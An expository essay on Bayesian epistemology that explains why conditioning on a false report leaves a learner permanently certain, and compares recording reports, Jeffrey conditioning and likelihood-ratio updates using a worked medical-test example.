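# Learning agents that cannot take back an observation they were told was true

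## How being told something becomes a permanent certainty

Bayesian epistemology studies degrees of belief and how a rational agent should change them as evidence arrives. Its standard rule for learning is conditioning, which researchers use in statistics, economics, robotics and cognitive science. An agent that conditions on an observation becomes certain of it, and no later evidence to which the agent gives a nonzero probability can reduce that certainty. This matters most when the observation is false, because an instrument failed or a witness lied. Philosophers have argued about this since at least the 1960s. A similar practical problem arises in machine learning when people correct something they told a language model earlier, or want a trained network to drop something it learned from bad data.

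### Credence and conditioning

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone who is 80% confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. An agent divides its credence among a list of possibilities, exactly one of which is actual, so that the shares add up to 1. Its credence in a proposition is the sum of the shares for the possibilities in which that proposition is true. For a fair die, each face gets 1/6, so "the roll is even" gets 1/2.

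A conditional probability, P(H given E), is the credence in H on the supposition that E is true. The ratio formula gives its value:

P(H given E) = P(H and E) / P(E), provided that P(E) is greater than 0.

The probability that the die shows a six, given an even roll, is 1/6 divided by 1/2, which is 1/3. Under conditioning, an agent that accepts E replaces each credence P(H) with P(H given E). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks this into steps. The agent lowers its credence in every possibility incompatible with E to zero, then multiplies the remaining credences by a common factor so that they sum to 1. On hearing that the roll was even, it gives 0 to one, three and five, and 1/3 each to two, four and six. The factor is the same for all the surviving possibilities because E is true in each of them, so E alone cannot favour one over another. An agent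 that was twice as confident in one of them as in another should therefore remain so.

### Why the certainty is permanent

Write P for the agent's credences before it accepts E, and Q for its credences afterwards. The proof takes two lines:

Q(E) = P(E given E) = P(E and E) / P(E) = 1.

Q(E given F) = Q(E and F) / Q(F) = Q(F) / Q(F) = 1, for every F with Q(F) > 0.

The second line holds because Q(not E) is 0. All of F's credence lies in possibilities where E is true, so "E and F" has the same credence as F alone. After the agent conditions on F, it still has credence 1 in E, and the same argument applies to the next input. In the steps above, a possibility at zero stays at zero whatever factor multiplies it. The result is a permanent certainty, meaning a credence of 1 that the learner's own update rule can never lower. *Conditionalization*, a survey chapter for the Blackwell Companion to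 Epistemology, draws the same conclusion and lists it first among the problems for the rule.

A credence of 1 is permanent only because of the rule and the ratio formula together. Meacham (2015), in *Understanding Conditionalization*, reads a credence of 1 as "virtually certain". For example, an agent should have credence 1 that an endless series of fair coin tosses lands tails at least once, even though heads forever is possible. Rescorla (2024), in *Bayesian defeat of certainties*, makes a similar point about continuous quantities. Nearly every exact value of an asteroid's velocity has probability zero in advance, but an astronomer may still learn one of them. Rescorla's account of how certainties can be lost starts from inputs of this kind.

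Conditioning causes trouble even when the observations are true. The Stanford entry uses an example from the philosopher William Talbott in which Bill is certain, on 15 March 1989, that he is having spaghetti for dinner. A year later he has forgotten what he ate, but by conditioning alone he should still be certain. Many also find Regularity plausible, the principle that an agent should never give credence 0 to anything logically possible. An agent that conditions on ordinary facts about the world violates this principle with the first observation that rules anything out.

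Rescorla defends the permanence of certainties against an example from Timothy Williamson. Someone puts a red ball and a black ball into an empty bag, then draws 10,000 times with replacement and gets red every time. Williamson thinks the person should stop being certain that a black ball went in. Under conditioning the person must stay certain, because the run of reds has a positive probability, though a tiny one (one half to the power 10,000). Rescorla replies that unlikely things happen, and that a person who was certain of putting the black ball in may instead come to doubt that it is still there, since it could have slipped out through a hole. If the person made a mistake, it was becoming certain in the first place. That seems right, but it leaves a learner no way to correct a mistake after accepting a report, and a learner that takes in thousands of reports will sometimes accept one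 it shouldn't.

### A false test result

Rescorla's case False Alarm gives a numerical example of the problem. In the original, a patient misreads his own medical report. Suppose instead that a nurse tells an agent the result. The disease has a base rate of 2.5%. The test is positive for 95% of people who have the disease (its sensitivity) and 5% of people who don't (its false positive rate). The nurse says the result was positive, but it was actually negative.

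Before the nurse speaks, the agent can work out how likely a positive result is by adding up the two ways of getting one:

P(positive) = 0.95 × 0.025 + 0.05 × 0.975 = 0.0725.

The ratio formula then gives the credence in disease for each result:

P(disease given positive) = (0.95 × 0.025) / 0.0725 = 19/58, or about 0.33.

P(disease given negative) = (0.05 × 0.025) / 0.9275 = 1/742, or about 0.0013.

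Suppose 4,000 people are tested for a disease that 100 of them have. The test is positive for 95 of those 100 and for 195 of the 3,900 others. So 95 of the 290 people who test positive have the disease, or 19 in 58, compared with only 5 of the 3,710 who test negative.

| Credence in | Before any result | After conditioning on "positive" | After conditioning on "negative" instead |
|---|---|---|---|
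| positive | 0.0725 | 1 | 0 |
| negative | 0.9275 | 0 | 1 |
| disease | 0.025 | 19/58 | 1/742 |

The nurse's mistake leaves the agent's credence in disease about 243 times higher than the true result would have. The nurse then returns and says the result was negative. To condition on "negative", the agent must divide P(disease and negative) by P(negative), but both are now 0, and 0/0 is undefined. The agent therefore cannot move from the middle column of the table to the right-hand one, even though it could have calculated the figure of 1/742 before the nurse's mistake.

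The figure cannot be recovered from the credences in the middle column. Rescorla notes that they are compatible with any probability of disease given a negative result, including 1/742, 0.5 and 0.9999. Brian Skyrms, whom Rescorla quotes, described this in 1983 as a peculiar sense in which an agent loses information every time it learns something. The agent loses the relative probabilities of the possibilities it has just ruled out.

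The agent also loses the source of the observation if it conditions on "positive" alone. Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, objects that Bayes' rule uses only the set of possible worlds in which E is true and ignores how E was learned. If an observer reads on a sign that at least one of two tossed coins landed heads, the chance that both did is 1/3. If the observer instead sees one of the coins land heads, without being able to tell which one, and the other is out of sight, the chance is 1/2. "At least one landed heads" has credence 1 in both cases. In the medical case, "positive" at credence 1 looks the same whether it came from a careful laboratory or a tired nurse. The same is true of a poisoned observation, a false input that someone plants to mislead the learner.

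Indirect evidence can still change the agent's credence in disease, but it doesn't remove the false observation. Suppose a second test, independent of the first given the patient's true condition, comes out negative. The agent can condition on this result because it has positive probability, and its credence in disease falls from 19/58 to exactly 1/40, the base rate. The second result has only cancelled the effect of the false one, whereas an agent that had never heard from the nurse would be at 1/742 after the same negative result. The first agent also remains certain that the first test was positive, so it now believes that the two tests disagree.

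Evidence about the first test does even less to correct the agent. Suppose the laboratory sends a printout that reads "negative", and the agent thinks printouts are wrong one time in a thousand, whoever the patient is. The printout has positive probability, so the agent can condition on it. But the agent has credence 1 in "positive", so it concludes that this printout is one of the rare misprints, and its credence in disease does not change. If it was unsure how often the printer errs, it will also trust the printer less, even though the printout is correct and the "positive" it was told is false.

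### Conditioning on a falsehood

Some formulations of the rule cover only true inputs. Frank Ramsey's early statement concerns a "fact observed", and John Earman's later one concerns what an agent has "learned for sure". A defender of the rule could therefore say that the agent who believed the nurse never learned anything, so the rule is not to blame. Rescorla, in *On the Proper Formulation of Conditionalization*, calls such formulations factive and argues against relying on them, because perception, testimony and memory can all go wrong. The data that scientists condition on, such as instrument readings, fossil datings and interest rates, concern the outside world, and scientists can be wrong about them. An agent that conditions on a false input ends up with what Rescorla calls misplaced certainty, which is credence 1 in something false.

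Rescorla's point is hard to avoid when designing a learner, because the learner can't tell a false observation it has accepted from a true one. It therefore can't tell when to apply a rule that covers only true observations.

The factive reading also limits the standard defences of conditioning. One is the betting argument that an agent that updates in any other way can be offered a series of bets that it regards as individually fair but that together lose money whatever happens. Rescorla points out that the familiar versions of this argument assume that the agent becomes certain of something true. The other main defence appeals to expected accuracy, and Miriam Schoenfield has shown that it works only if the agent is certain beforehand that whatever it becomes certain of will be true. So these arguments do not directly support conditioning on a nurse's word.

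Richard Jeffrey rejected the view that only learning certainties can justify a change of belief, which *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning* describes as a dogma of classical Bayesianism. Rescorla answers that scientists routinely condition on certainties and get good results, so replacing the practice entirely would have serious drawbacks. I think a working statistician would accept both points and treat conditioning on certainties as an idealisation that is useful until an input turns out to be wrong.

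### Stuck credences and lingering influence

A learner that should take an observation back can fail in two ways that are easily confused. One is permanent certainty, which ideal Bayesian agents show, and which can be checked by asking whether any further evidence could lower the credence. The other is residual influence, the effect that a withdrawn observation still has on a system's outputs. A system can have residual influence without being certain of anything, and measuring it requires comparison with a second system that never received the observation, as with the 1/40 and the 1/742 above.

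Language models may show residual influence. Their standard output layer gives every possible next word a probability above zero, so they have no obvious counterpart to a credence stuck at 1, but an abandoned reading of earlier text can still affect their output. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) used sentences such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", where a reader first assumes the man hunted the deer and has to drop that reading at "ran". Across 22 models, reading such a sentence made the abandoned structure more likely in later text. On the main set of sentences, the effect was on average 76% as large as the effect of a sentence in which the deer really was the object.

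These models compute an internal state for each word they read, and later words draw on those states through attention. The states for "the deer" do not change when the model reads "ran". Ding also tested plain statements that a later sentence corrects, which is closer to the nurse's case. The original value kept influencing later predictions in eight of nine models, although in most of them the influence came through positions after the statement, not through the statement itself.

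That pull can be weakened without a new theory of belief. In *When Context Changes* (2026), shifting a model's attention from old values to the current one, without changing its weights, improved its answers in dialogues where a stated preference had changed. The method needs a separate program to identify which value is current. Training may also leave a residual influence, because each example slightly changes many weights and later examples change the same weights again, so the first example's effect is not stored in any one place.

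Three rival approaches change different parts of the Bayesian account. Jeffrey conditioning allows the input to be uncertain, so the nurse's word might raise the credence in "positive" only to 0.9, leaving room for a correction. AGM revision, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, lets the agent give up old beliefs, so it can drop "positive" and accept "negative" without contradiction. In defeasible reasoning, the agent records the reasons for its beliefs, so it can store that it believes "positive" because the nurse said so and withdraw the belief when that reason fails.

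## Recording the report instead of the fact

The agent in the last section never saw the test result. It heard a nurse say "positive" and conditioned on "the result is positive", which was false. It could have conditioned instead on "the nurse said the result is positive", which remains true after the nurse corrects herself. The agent would still become permanently certain of something, but only of what the nurse said, so it could later revise its credence in the result.

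An agent that records reports needs a source-reliability model to infer the fact from the report. This model is a set of probabilities for what the source would say if the fact were one way or the other. The probabilities can be rough, and the agent can revise them as it learns more about the source. While nothing contradicts the nurse, this agent behaves much like one that simply believes her, but the two behave differently when other evidence disagrees with her.

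### Two agents and three printed copies

Take two agents that both start with the earlier figures, including a credence of 0.0725 in a positive result. The fact agent conditions on "positive". The report agent conditions on "the nurse said positive", and in its model the nurse is right 98% of the time whether the result is positive or negative. Its new credence follows from the ratio formula:

P(nurse says positive) = 0.98 × 0.0725 + 0.02 × 0.9275 = 0.0896.

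P(positive given that she says so) = (0.98 × 0.0725) / 0.0896 = 0.79.

Even with a nurse this reliable, about one "positive" in five is wrong, because negative results are so much more common.

Both agents then receive three printed copies of the result from the hospital's records office, and all three read "negative". Both think there is a 1% chance that the office is unreliable, in which case it misprints half its copies. Otherwise it misprints 1% of them. Given whether the office is reliable, the misprints are independent.

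As with the laboratory's printout earlier, the fact agent has to treat every copy as a misprint. Two explanations remain, and the agent weighs each one by its credence times the probability of three misprints in a row:

Reliable office: 0.99 × 0.01³ = 0.00000099.

Unreliable office: 0.01 × 0.5³ = 0.00125.

The second number makes up 99.9% of the total. The report agent has four possibilities to weigh, because for it the result is still open:

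| Result and office | Credence before the copies | Probability of three "negative" copies | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive, reliable | 0.785 | 0.000001 | 0.0000008 |
| positive, unreliable | 0.0079 | 0.125 | 0.00099 |
| negative, reliable | 0.205 | 0.970 | 0.199 |
| negative, unreliable | 0.0021 | 0.125 | 0.00026 |

The third row has nearly all the weight. Dividing each product by the sum of the products gives the new credences, and the disease figures follow from the values 19/58 and 1/742 in the previous section.

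| Credence in | Fact agent, before and after the copies | Report agent, before and after the copies |
|---|---|---|
| positive | 1, then 1 | 0.79, then 0.005 |
| office unreliable | 0.01, then 0.999 | 0.01, then 0.006 |
| disease | 0.33, then 0.33 | 0.26, then 0.003 |

The nurse's mistake still has a small effect on the report agent. After the same three copies, an agent that never heard from her would have a credence in disease of about 0.0014, roughly half the report agent's. More copies would shrink this effect further, but they cannot change the fact agent's credence in disease.

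### Where the blame goes

After its first error, the fact agent reasons correctly. An unreliable office is fifty times as likely as a reliable one to misprint a given copy, so each "negative" multiplies the agent's odds that the office is unreliable by fifty. Its credence that the office is unreliable rises from 1% to 34% after one copy, 96% after two and 99.9% after three.

The same thing happens whenever a false proposition has credence 1. True evidence against it is improbable under every hypothesis the agent has left, and conditioning favours the one that makes the evidence least surprising, which is usually that some other source is bad. If the agent had been certain that the office misprints exactly 1% of its copies, it would have concluded that a one-in-a-million run of misprints had happened by chance. If it had been certain that the office never misprints, the copies would have had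 probability 0 and the agent could not have conditioned on them.

The fact agent's misplaced distrust of the office also affects questions unrelated to the first patient. Suppose both agents have a credence of 0.0725 that a second patient's result is positive, and the office then prints "positive" for that patient. The report agent moves to 0.86. The fact agent moves only to 0.0726, because the nurse's one error has led it to treat a reliable office's copies as little better than coin tosses.

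This effect has no upper limit. The report agent multiplies the odds of a positive result by 49 (0.98 divided by 0.02) once, on the nurse's word, and later evidence can outweigh that. The fact agent has in effect multiplied those odds by infinity, and every further honest copy makes it more wrong about the office. Someone planting a false observation therefore only has to get it accepted once, because the agent will then trust honest sources less when they contradict it.

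A general argument also supports the report agent's choice. Schoenfield (2017), in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, proved that an agent which learns P maximizes expected accuracy, as judged by its prior credences, by conditioning on "I learned P". The agent adopts its update rule's credences for P in exactly the cases where it learns P, so those credences should fit those cases, which may differ from the cases where P is true. The proof measures accuracy by a strictly proper score, meaning one on which any set of probabilities has a better expected score than every alternative when the expectation is calculated from those same probabilities. On such a score, the best credences for a set of cases are the prior credences conditional on being in that set.

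The two sets of cases are the same if the agent is certain that whatever it learns is true and that exactly one of the things it might learn is true. The second condition holds for "positive" and "negative", but the first fails if the nurse errs 2% of the time. When she says "positive", the expected squared error about the result is 0.207 for the fact agent and 0.164 for the report agent. Both figures are calculated from the agent's own model of the nurse, which may be wrong.

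### Errors the model leaves out

Recording the report helps only if the model gives some probability to the error that actually occurred. A report agent that is certain the nurse is never wrong will assign a credence of 1 to "positive" and then behave like the fact agent. Near-certainty is almost as bad for a while. If the agent thinks the nurse is wrong one time in a million, then after the three copies it is still 99% confident that the result is positive and 99% confident that the office is unreliable. It does eventually recover, but its credence in "positive" falls below one half only after ten "negative" copies in total.

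If the model includes the possibility of the error, the report agent can correct for it completely. Suppose the model allows that the nurse read from another patient's file, which would make her report unrelated to this patient. If the report agent learns that she did, its credence in "positive" returns to exactly 0.0725. It still has credence 1 that she made the report, but the report no longer affects the diagnosis. The fact agent's credence in "positive" would stay at 1 even if it learned the same thing.

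In *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence; or Commutativity and Holism*, Gallow discusses Jonathan Weisberg's argument that when a belief comes directly from experience, neither conditioning nor Jeffrey conditioning allows later information to undercut it by breaking the link between the experience and the belief. The report agent avoids this problem in the case of the file because its belief about the patient came indirectly, through a model of the nurse, and the link that breaks is part of that model.

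Sources that fail together are harder to handle. The agents' model already includes one shared cause of failure, the unreliable office. If the agent had been sure of a 1% misprint rate, three copies would have lowered its credence in "positive" to about 0.000004, more than a thousand times lower than 0.005. Suppose instead that the office prints every copy faultlessly from a single file, and that 1% of files contain the wrong result. The first copy should lower the credence in "positive" from 0.79 to 0.037, and further copies should not change it. If the file contains a typing error, an agent that treats the copies as independent will become almost certain of the wrong result.

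*Imaginary Foundations* (Schwarz 2018) has an example with the same structure. Someone looks twice at a tablecloth in a dimly lit room, from the same spot. The second look should change their beliefs little, because it is so similar to the first. An equally unclear look from another angle would change them more. In Schwarz's figures, red, green and blue start at 1/3 each, and the visual signal has probability 1/4 if the cloth is green and 1/8 if it is red or blue. The first look raises green to 1/2. An observer who treated each repeat as independent would raise it to 2/3 on the second look and to 99.8% by the tenth, even though the looks after the first add almost no information.

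The agent also has to know how reports are selected. In the Monty Hall problem, a prize is behind one of three doors, and the contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the prize is and always reveals a goat behind another door, opens door 2. Conditioning on "there is a goat behind door 2" gives door 1 a probability of 1/2. Conditioning on "the host showed me a goat behind door 2" gives 1/3, which is correct if the host chooses at random when both other doors hide goats. If the host had instead opened one of the other two doors at random and happened to reveal a goat, the same report would make 1/2 correct.

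A dishonest go-between can exploit this without forging anything. Suppose the go-between keeps ordering copies from the records office and forwards only the ones that read "negative", stopping at three. Even if the result is positive and the office is reliable, misprints will eventually supply three such copies, after about 300 orders. Three "negative" copies would therefore arrive whatever the result was, so the report agent should stay at 0.79. If it assumes that only three copies were ordered, it will drop to 0.005.

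An agent can also go wrong by ignoring silence. Suppose a nurse who never errs speaks up only when a result is positive. An agent that conditions on "positive" when she speaks and does nothing when she is silent can only become more confident of a positive result. Its credence will average 0.14 over the possible outcomes, almost double the 0.0725 it started with. To avoid this, it must also condition on having heard nothing. Gallow, in *Updating for Externalists*, attributes a similar result to Bernhard Salow. On this result, if an agent can't always tell from its evidence what its total evidence is, conditioning lets it deliberately delude itself by designing experiments that are guaranteed to raise its credence.

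A report needs a date too. Schwarz describes a robot rolling towards a wall. The robot receives a signal that the wall is 5 metres away and, a little later, another that it is 4 metres away. If the robot keeps only the distances, it will think one of the signals was faulty. It should record that the first signal indicated 5 metres at the time.

The agent's record of the report can also be false. The agent may have misheard, or someone may have edited its log later, as in attacks on the stored memories of language models. The agent is then certain that the nurse said "positive" when she said "negative". If she later insists on what she really said, the agent will conclude that she is forgetful or lying, so it blames the nurse where the fact agent blamed the records office. This is better for the diagnosis, because the agent's credence in "positive" can still respond to the printed copies.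 But its trust in the nurse can now fall without limit, for the same reason that the fact agent's trust in the office did.

### Whether any input has to be certain

The agent could retreat again and condition on "the log contains an entry that the nurse said positive", with an error rate for the log. If it could also misread the log, it could retreat a step further. Some philosophers think this retreat ends at an input about which the agent cannot be mistaken. Permanent certainty about that input would do no harm, because the agent would never need to take it back. The idea is appealing for a machine because, even if its camera is faulty, the bits that reach its main program are the bits the program received.

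David Lewis took a version of this view. Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, quotes him as saying that his advice to condition is for an idealised subject who "runs no risk of mistaking his evidence". Such a subject can only lose by hedging. Lewis thought that Jeffrey's advice, which allows for uncertain inputs, suited fallible subjects, so he saw no real disagreement between them.

Schoenfield doubts that the retreat works. Someone about to turn on the radio might learn that it is raining in Singapore, but it could be raining there without their learning it. Perhaps they learn only that the radio reports rain, but the radio could be reporting rain while they hear static. They might retreat further, to having an experience as of hearing the report, but they could hear a British accent and a pause before "Singapore" without noticing either. The retreat succeeds only if every rational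 agent is certain in advance that it will learn only facts about its experience, and that it will learn all of them. Small children seem to learn things before they have any concept of their own experience, so it is hard to believe that every rational agent is certain it will learn only such facts.

Rescorla adds that people are arguably fallible even about their own present mental states. He also objects that scientists do not use such states as data outside a few areas of psychology. This second objection is a good one against describing scientists' evidence in this way, but it is weaker against building a learner that works this way, because an engineer can log an instrument's output and calibration history whether or not anyone calls them evidence.

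Schoenfield's own rule has the same difficulty. An agent that conditions on "I learned P" becomes certain that it learned P, and the proof requires it to be right about this every time. Aaron Bronfman suggests comparing only the update rules that the agent can competently carry out, which might exclude this one. Schoenfield answers that the best rule would then depend on each agent's limitations, or on its beliefs about them, and would not be as tidy as conditioning. She thinks that people who dislike the demand for certainty do better to deny that rational updating means maximising expected accuracy.

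### Schwarz's artificial propositions

Schwarz tries to keep the input certain while leaving the agent nothing to be wrong about. He considers how to build a robot that looks for mushrooms. Its visual sensor produces electrical signals, and any one signal has several possible causes. A small cube nearby can produce the same signal as a large cube further away, and a red cube in white light can produce the same signal as a white cube in red light.

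The robot could store, for each signal, a fixed set of credences in the possible causes. That would throw away what it already knew. Suppose a signal occurs equally often under two conditions, and the robot has good earlier evidence for one of them. The fixed credences would reset the two to equal. It works better to store the probability of each signal given each condition and let Bayes' rule combine this with the robot's current credences. If the robot holds these signal probabilities as part of its own credences, it can also learn that its sensor behaves differently in a new environment. At this point the robot is simply conditioning on the signal:

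new P(A) = old P(A given the signal).

Schwarz argues that a mushroom-hunting robot needs only a distinct tag for each signal, such as "A", "B" or "C", and doesn't need beliefs about the electrochemistry of its own wiring. When a signal arrives, the robot becomes certain of the matching tag. Schwarz calls the tags imaginary propositions, by analogy with imaginary numbers, and calls propositions about the environment real ones. Only the imaginary propositions become certain in this way. The robot's credences in real propositions generally move to values between 0 and 1, so all of them remain open to correction.

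The proposal resembles an old empiricist theory in which all knowledge rests on infallible beliefs about "sense data", inner items such as patches of colour. Critics of that theory objected that there are no such items, and that people do not have infallible inner access to them. Schwarz replies that the tags encode how the robot is disposed to change its beliefs when a signal comes in, and do not describe an inner realm. The robot also does not have to notice a tag or reason from it, because conditioning is not an inference with premises. Haze (2023), in *Modal Inertness and the Zombie Argument*, takes the model to suggest that propositions like these tags do not describe the world at all. If so, they can never be false, and certainty about them is harmless.

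Another objection is that the tags explain nothing by themselves. When litmus paper turns red, a chemist should become confident that the solution is acidic, but nothing in the model requires this. The chemist's confidence depends on the prior probability of an acid given that tag, and an agent with strange enough priors could take the same experience as strong evidence that the paper is blue. Schwarz accepts this and adds that ordinary conditioning has the same gap. He thinks there must be further constraints on reasonable priors but does not settle where they come from. The gap is large for a learner that has to deal with liars and faulty instruments, because its model of source reliability consists of exactly these priors.

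Even if a tag cannot be false, a fault between the sensor and the database might store the wrong one, such as "A" when the signal should have produced "B". If the tags describe nothing, the robot then has no false belief about its input, but its beliefs about mushrooms shift just as they would if it had one. In a later post, *Isaacs and Russell on updating without evidence*, Schwarz grants that an agent's new beliefs might not perfectly track even the state of its own sensor.

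Conditioning a large model on raw signals is also often impractical because it takes too much computation. Schwarz suggests that brains may take a short cut by having a sensory module work out a single best guess about the surroundings and pass that on as the input. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal even to someone who knows they are equal. The module's guess persists, but the person treats it as a report from their own eyes instead of becoming certain of it.

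Isaacs and Russell (2022), in *Updating Without Evidence*, drop the requirement that the input be certain. They consider agents whose beliefs do not track any interesting fact perfectly, and ask which plan for forming beliefs such an agent should expect to be most accurate. One of their cases, retold by Schwarz, comes from Maria Lasonen-Aarnio. Someone always recognises a friend who walks in but sometimes mistakes a stranger for the friend. On one account, this person has conclusive evidence when the visitor really is the friend, and conditioning on it would give a credence of 1. The best plan gives 2/3 whenever the visitor seems to be the friend, assuming that friend and stranger are equally likely and that half of strangers are mistaken for the friend. Schwarz agrees with the verdict but thinks their proofs depend on implausible restrictions on which plans are available. He says he has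 no good formal model of limited sensitivity to offer in their place, so he cannot show that his own proposal is the most accurate.

The disagreement may matter less than it seems, because of a theorem that Huttegger extends from work by Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell. The theorem concerns an agent with one prior and a finite set of credences it might move to, which need not come from conditioning on anything the agent can express. An outside observer can represent these possible changes as conditioning in a larger space of possibilities exactly when the prior is a weighted average of the possible later credences. The report agent meets this condition, because it moves to 0.79 if the nurse says "positive" and to 0.0016 if she says "negative", and with weights of 0.0896 and 0.9104 these average to its prior of 0.0725. The agent that ignored silence can only raise its credence to 1 or leave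 it the same, so it meets the condition only if the rise gets a weight of zero, as though the nurse would never speak. Brian Skyrms described an automaton of the kind the theorem allows. It seems to its engineer to shift its probabilities without conditioning on anything, but it actually conditions on propositions in a machine language that the engineer cannot read.

An agent can therefore update sensibly without being certain of any of its own propositions. But the test is a weak safeguard against false reports, because the fact agent passes it too. Its later credence will be either 1 or 0, and the average of these is 0.0725 when they are weighted by 0.0725 and 0.9275. Those weights are also the agent's probabilities of hearing "positive" and "negative" from a nurse who never made a mistake.

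## Accepting an observation with less than certainty

The report agent of the last section still becomes certain that the nurse spoke. Richard Jeffrey, an American philosopher of probability, held that people often learn from experience without becoming certain of any proposition, and he proposed a rule for such cases, now called Jeffrey conditioning. Under this rule, the agent changes its credence in an observation to a new value, which may be below 1, and then adjusts its other credences to fit. If the new value is strictly between 0 and 1, later evidence can raise or lower it.

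Jeffrey rejected the philosopher C. I. Lewis's 1946 claim that if anything is to be probable, then something must be certain. Lewis held that an uncertain belief about the world must rest on a certain belief about something else, such as how things look. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, Jeffrey uses an example from Diaconis and Zabell to show why this seems wrong. A listener knows that the voice on a recording of Shakespeare belongs to either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud, and gives each a probability of about 0.5. On hearing the voice, the listener moves to about 0.9 for Gielgud. Definite features of the sound caused the change, but the listener cannot describe them in a sentence, and would not recognise the right sentence if someone else wrote it down, so the listener has nothing to condition on. Jeffrey thinks that people recognise faces, handwriting and familiar foods in the same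 way.

The example shows that someone can have good reason for a credence of 0.9 without being able to state the evidence for it. It does not prove that an input learned with certainty is impossible, because a designer could attach one of Schwarz's tags to the sound and condition on the tag.

### Jeffrey's rule

In Jeffrey's best-known case, someone looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight. In the figures that Yablo repeats, the observer starts with credences of 0.30 in green, 0.30 in blue and 0.40 in violet, and the look changes these to 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The three colours form a partition, which is a list of propositions of which exactly one is true. Write P for the old credences, Q for the new ones, and E1, E2 and so on for the members of the partition. Jeffrey's rule for any other proposition H is:

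Q(H) = Q(E1) × P(H given E1) + Q(E2) × P(H given E2) + ...

Suppose half of the shop's green cloth is wool, along with 20% of the blue and 10% of the violet. Before the observer looks at the cloth, their credence that it is wool is 0.25. Afterwards it is 0.70 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.1, or about 0.41. Ordinary conditioning is the special case where one member of the partition gets a credence of 1.

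The rule follows from the probability axioms if the update is rigid, meaning Q(H given E) equals P(H given E) for every member E of the partition. Jeffrey shows that rigidity is also necessary. Whether an update is rigid depends on the experience. If the candlelight reveals only the cloth's colour, the observer's opinion about how much green cloth is wool shouldn't change. If it also reveals the weave, that opinion should change, and the formula gives the wrong answer.

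The nurse's case works in the same way. Suppose her word moves the agent's credence in "positive" from 0.0725 to 0.9. Then:

Q(disease) = 0.9 × 19/58 + 0.1 × 1/742 = 0.295.

This is a little below the 0.33 of the agent that became certain, but this agent can also make sense of a correction. The calculation assumes that the nurse's report is evidence about the disease only through the test result. If she is also more likely to say "positive" about patients who look ill, rigidity fails. *Updating Probabilities* (2014) compares Jeffrey conditioning on the facts alone with conditioning in a larger space that includes what the agent observed. The two agree only under a condition of this kind, and the paper finds few nontrivial situations that meet it. The condition may be realistic when every observation concerns the same partition, as when the nurse only ever reports "positive" or "negative".

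### Virtual evidence

The computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed a different format for uncertain inputs, called virtual evidence. The source supplies a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the input is if E is true than if E is false. The agent multiplies its odds on E, P(E)/P(not E), by this ratio.

The agent's odds on "positive" start at 0.0725/0.9275, or 0.078. A credence of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9, so the nurse's word must have a likelihood ratio of 9/0.078, or about 115, to move the agent that far. A nurse who is right 99.1% of the time would provide this ratio. The nurse in the last section was right 98% of the time, which gave a ratio of 49 and raised the report agent's credence to 0.79. Virtual evidence therefore gives the same answer as conditioning on the report, but the agent doesn't need a proposition about the report.

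If the nurse withdraws her report, the agent can multiply its odds on "positive" by the inverse ratio, about 1/115. Its credence in "positive" then returns to exactly 0.0725 and its credence in disease to 0.025. An agent that conditioned on "positive" cannot do this, because conditioning multiplied its odds by infinity and no ratio reverses that.

The reversal also works after other evidence has arrived, as long as the agent has kept the ratio. Suppose the second, independent test from earlier comes back negative before the nurse withdraws her report. Multiplying by the inverse ratio then gives the agent credences of 0.051 in "positive" and 1/742 in disease, exactly what they would be if it had never heard from her. A Jeffrey shift that moved "positive" back to its original 0.0725 would leave the credence in disease at 0.0019, about 40% too high, because the second test has made a positive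 first result less likely. To use a Jeffrey shift correctly, someone would first have to work out the new target of 0.051.

### What the two formats ask of a source

Suppose one source leads the agent to set the probability of "positive" to 0.9 and another leads it to choose 0.6. Under Jeffrey's rule, the later shift overrides the earlier one. Likelihood ratios give the same result in either order because they are multiplied together. The ratio of 19 in the table would take the agent from 0.0725 to 0.6.

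| Inputs, in order | Final credence in "positive" | Final credence in disease |
|---|---|---|
| shift to 0.9, then shift to 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.197 |
| shift to 0.6, then shift to 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.295 |
| ratio of 115, then ratio of 19 | 0.994 | 0.326 |
| ratio of 19, then ratio of 115 | 0.994 | 0.326 |

The input "0.6" means different things in the first two rows. It is strong evidence for a positive result when the agent starts at 0.0725, but evidence against one, with a ratio of 1/6, when the agent starts at 0.9. According to *Conditionalization*, Marc Lange argued in 2000 that this order dependence need not be a defect, because changing the order of two numbers is not the same as changing the order of two experiences. The experience that takes an agent from 0.0725 to 0.6 would take an agent from 0.9 to 0.994.

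Order can also matter when the inputs concern different propositions. *Reasoning With Qualitative Probabilities Can Be Tractable* (2013), which applies Jeffrey's rule to a coarser scale of degrees of surprise, warns that this can happen when the propositions depend on each other. The two medical tests are an example, since both depend on the disease. If the agent sets the probability of "first test positive" to 0.9 and then that of "second test positive" to 0.6, the second ends at 0.6 and the first rises to 0.93. In the reverse order, the first ends at 0.9 and the second at 0.87.

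*Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) suggests that an agent with incompatible inputs might blend them and update once. Blending 0.9 and 0.6 equally gives 0.75. Blending seems sensible if two experts are reading the same blurred printout, but it loses information if the inputs come from independent evidence, since each source on its own made a positive result much more likely.

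A source that supplies a Jeffrey shift must state how confident the agent should be after considering all the evidence, so it needs to know what the agent already believes and why. With a likelihood ratio, the source only has to judge its own evidence, but someone must then check that the agent hasn't already counted it. If the nurse's message arrives twice by mistake, a second shift to 0.9 changes nothing, but applying a ratio of 115 a second time raises the agent's confidence to 0.999.

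In *Jeffrey Conditionalization*, Trpin (2019) gives an example of what can happen when the input has the wrong meaning. A microbiologist called Freya has a sample of either strain A or strain B and gives each a probability of 0.5. A certain characteristic is present in 75% of the parts of a strain A sample and in every part of a strain B sample. The sample is strain B, so every part has the characteristic. Freya inspects 40 different parts and each time becomes 70% confident that the characteristic is present. Under Jeffrey's rule, she ends up 99% confident that the sample is strain A. Even if she had started out 99% confident of strain B, two inspections would have lowered that confidence to 53%.

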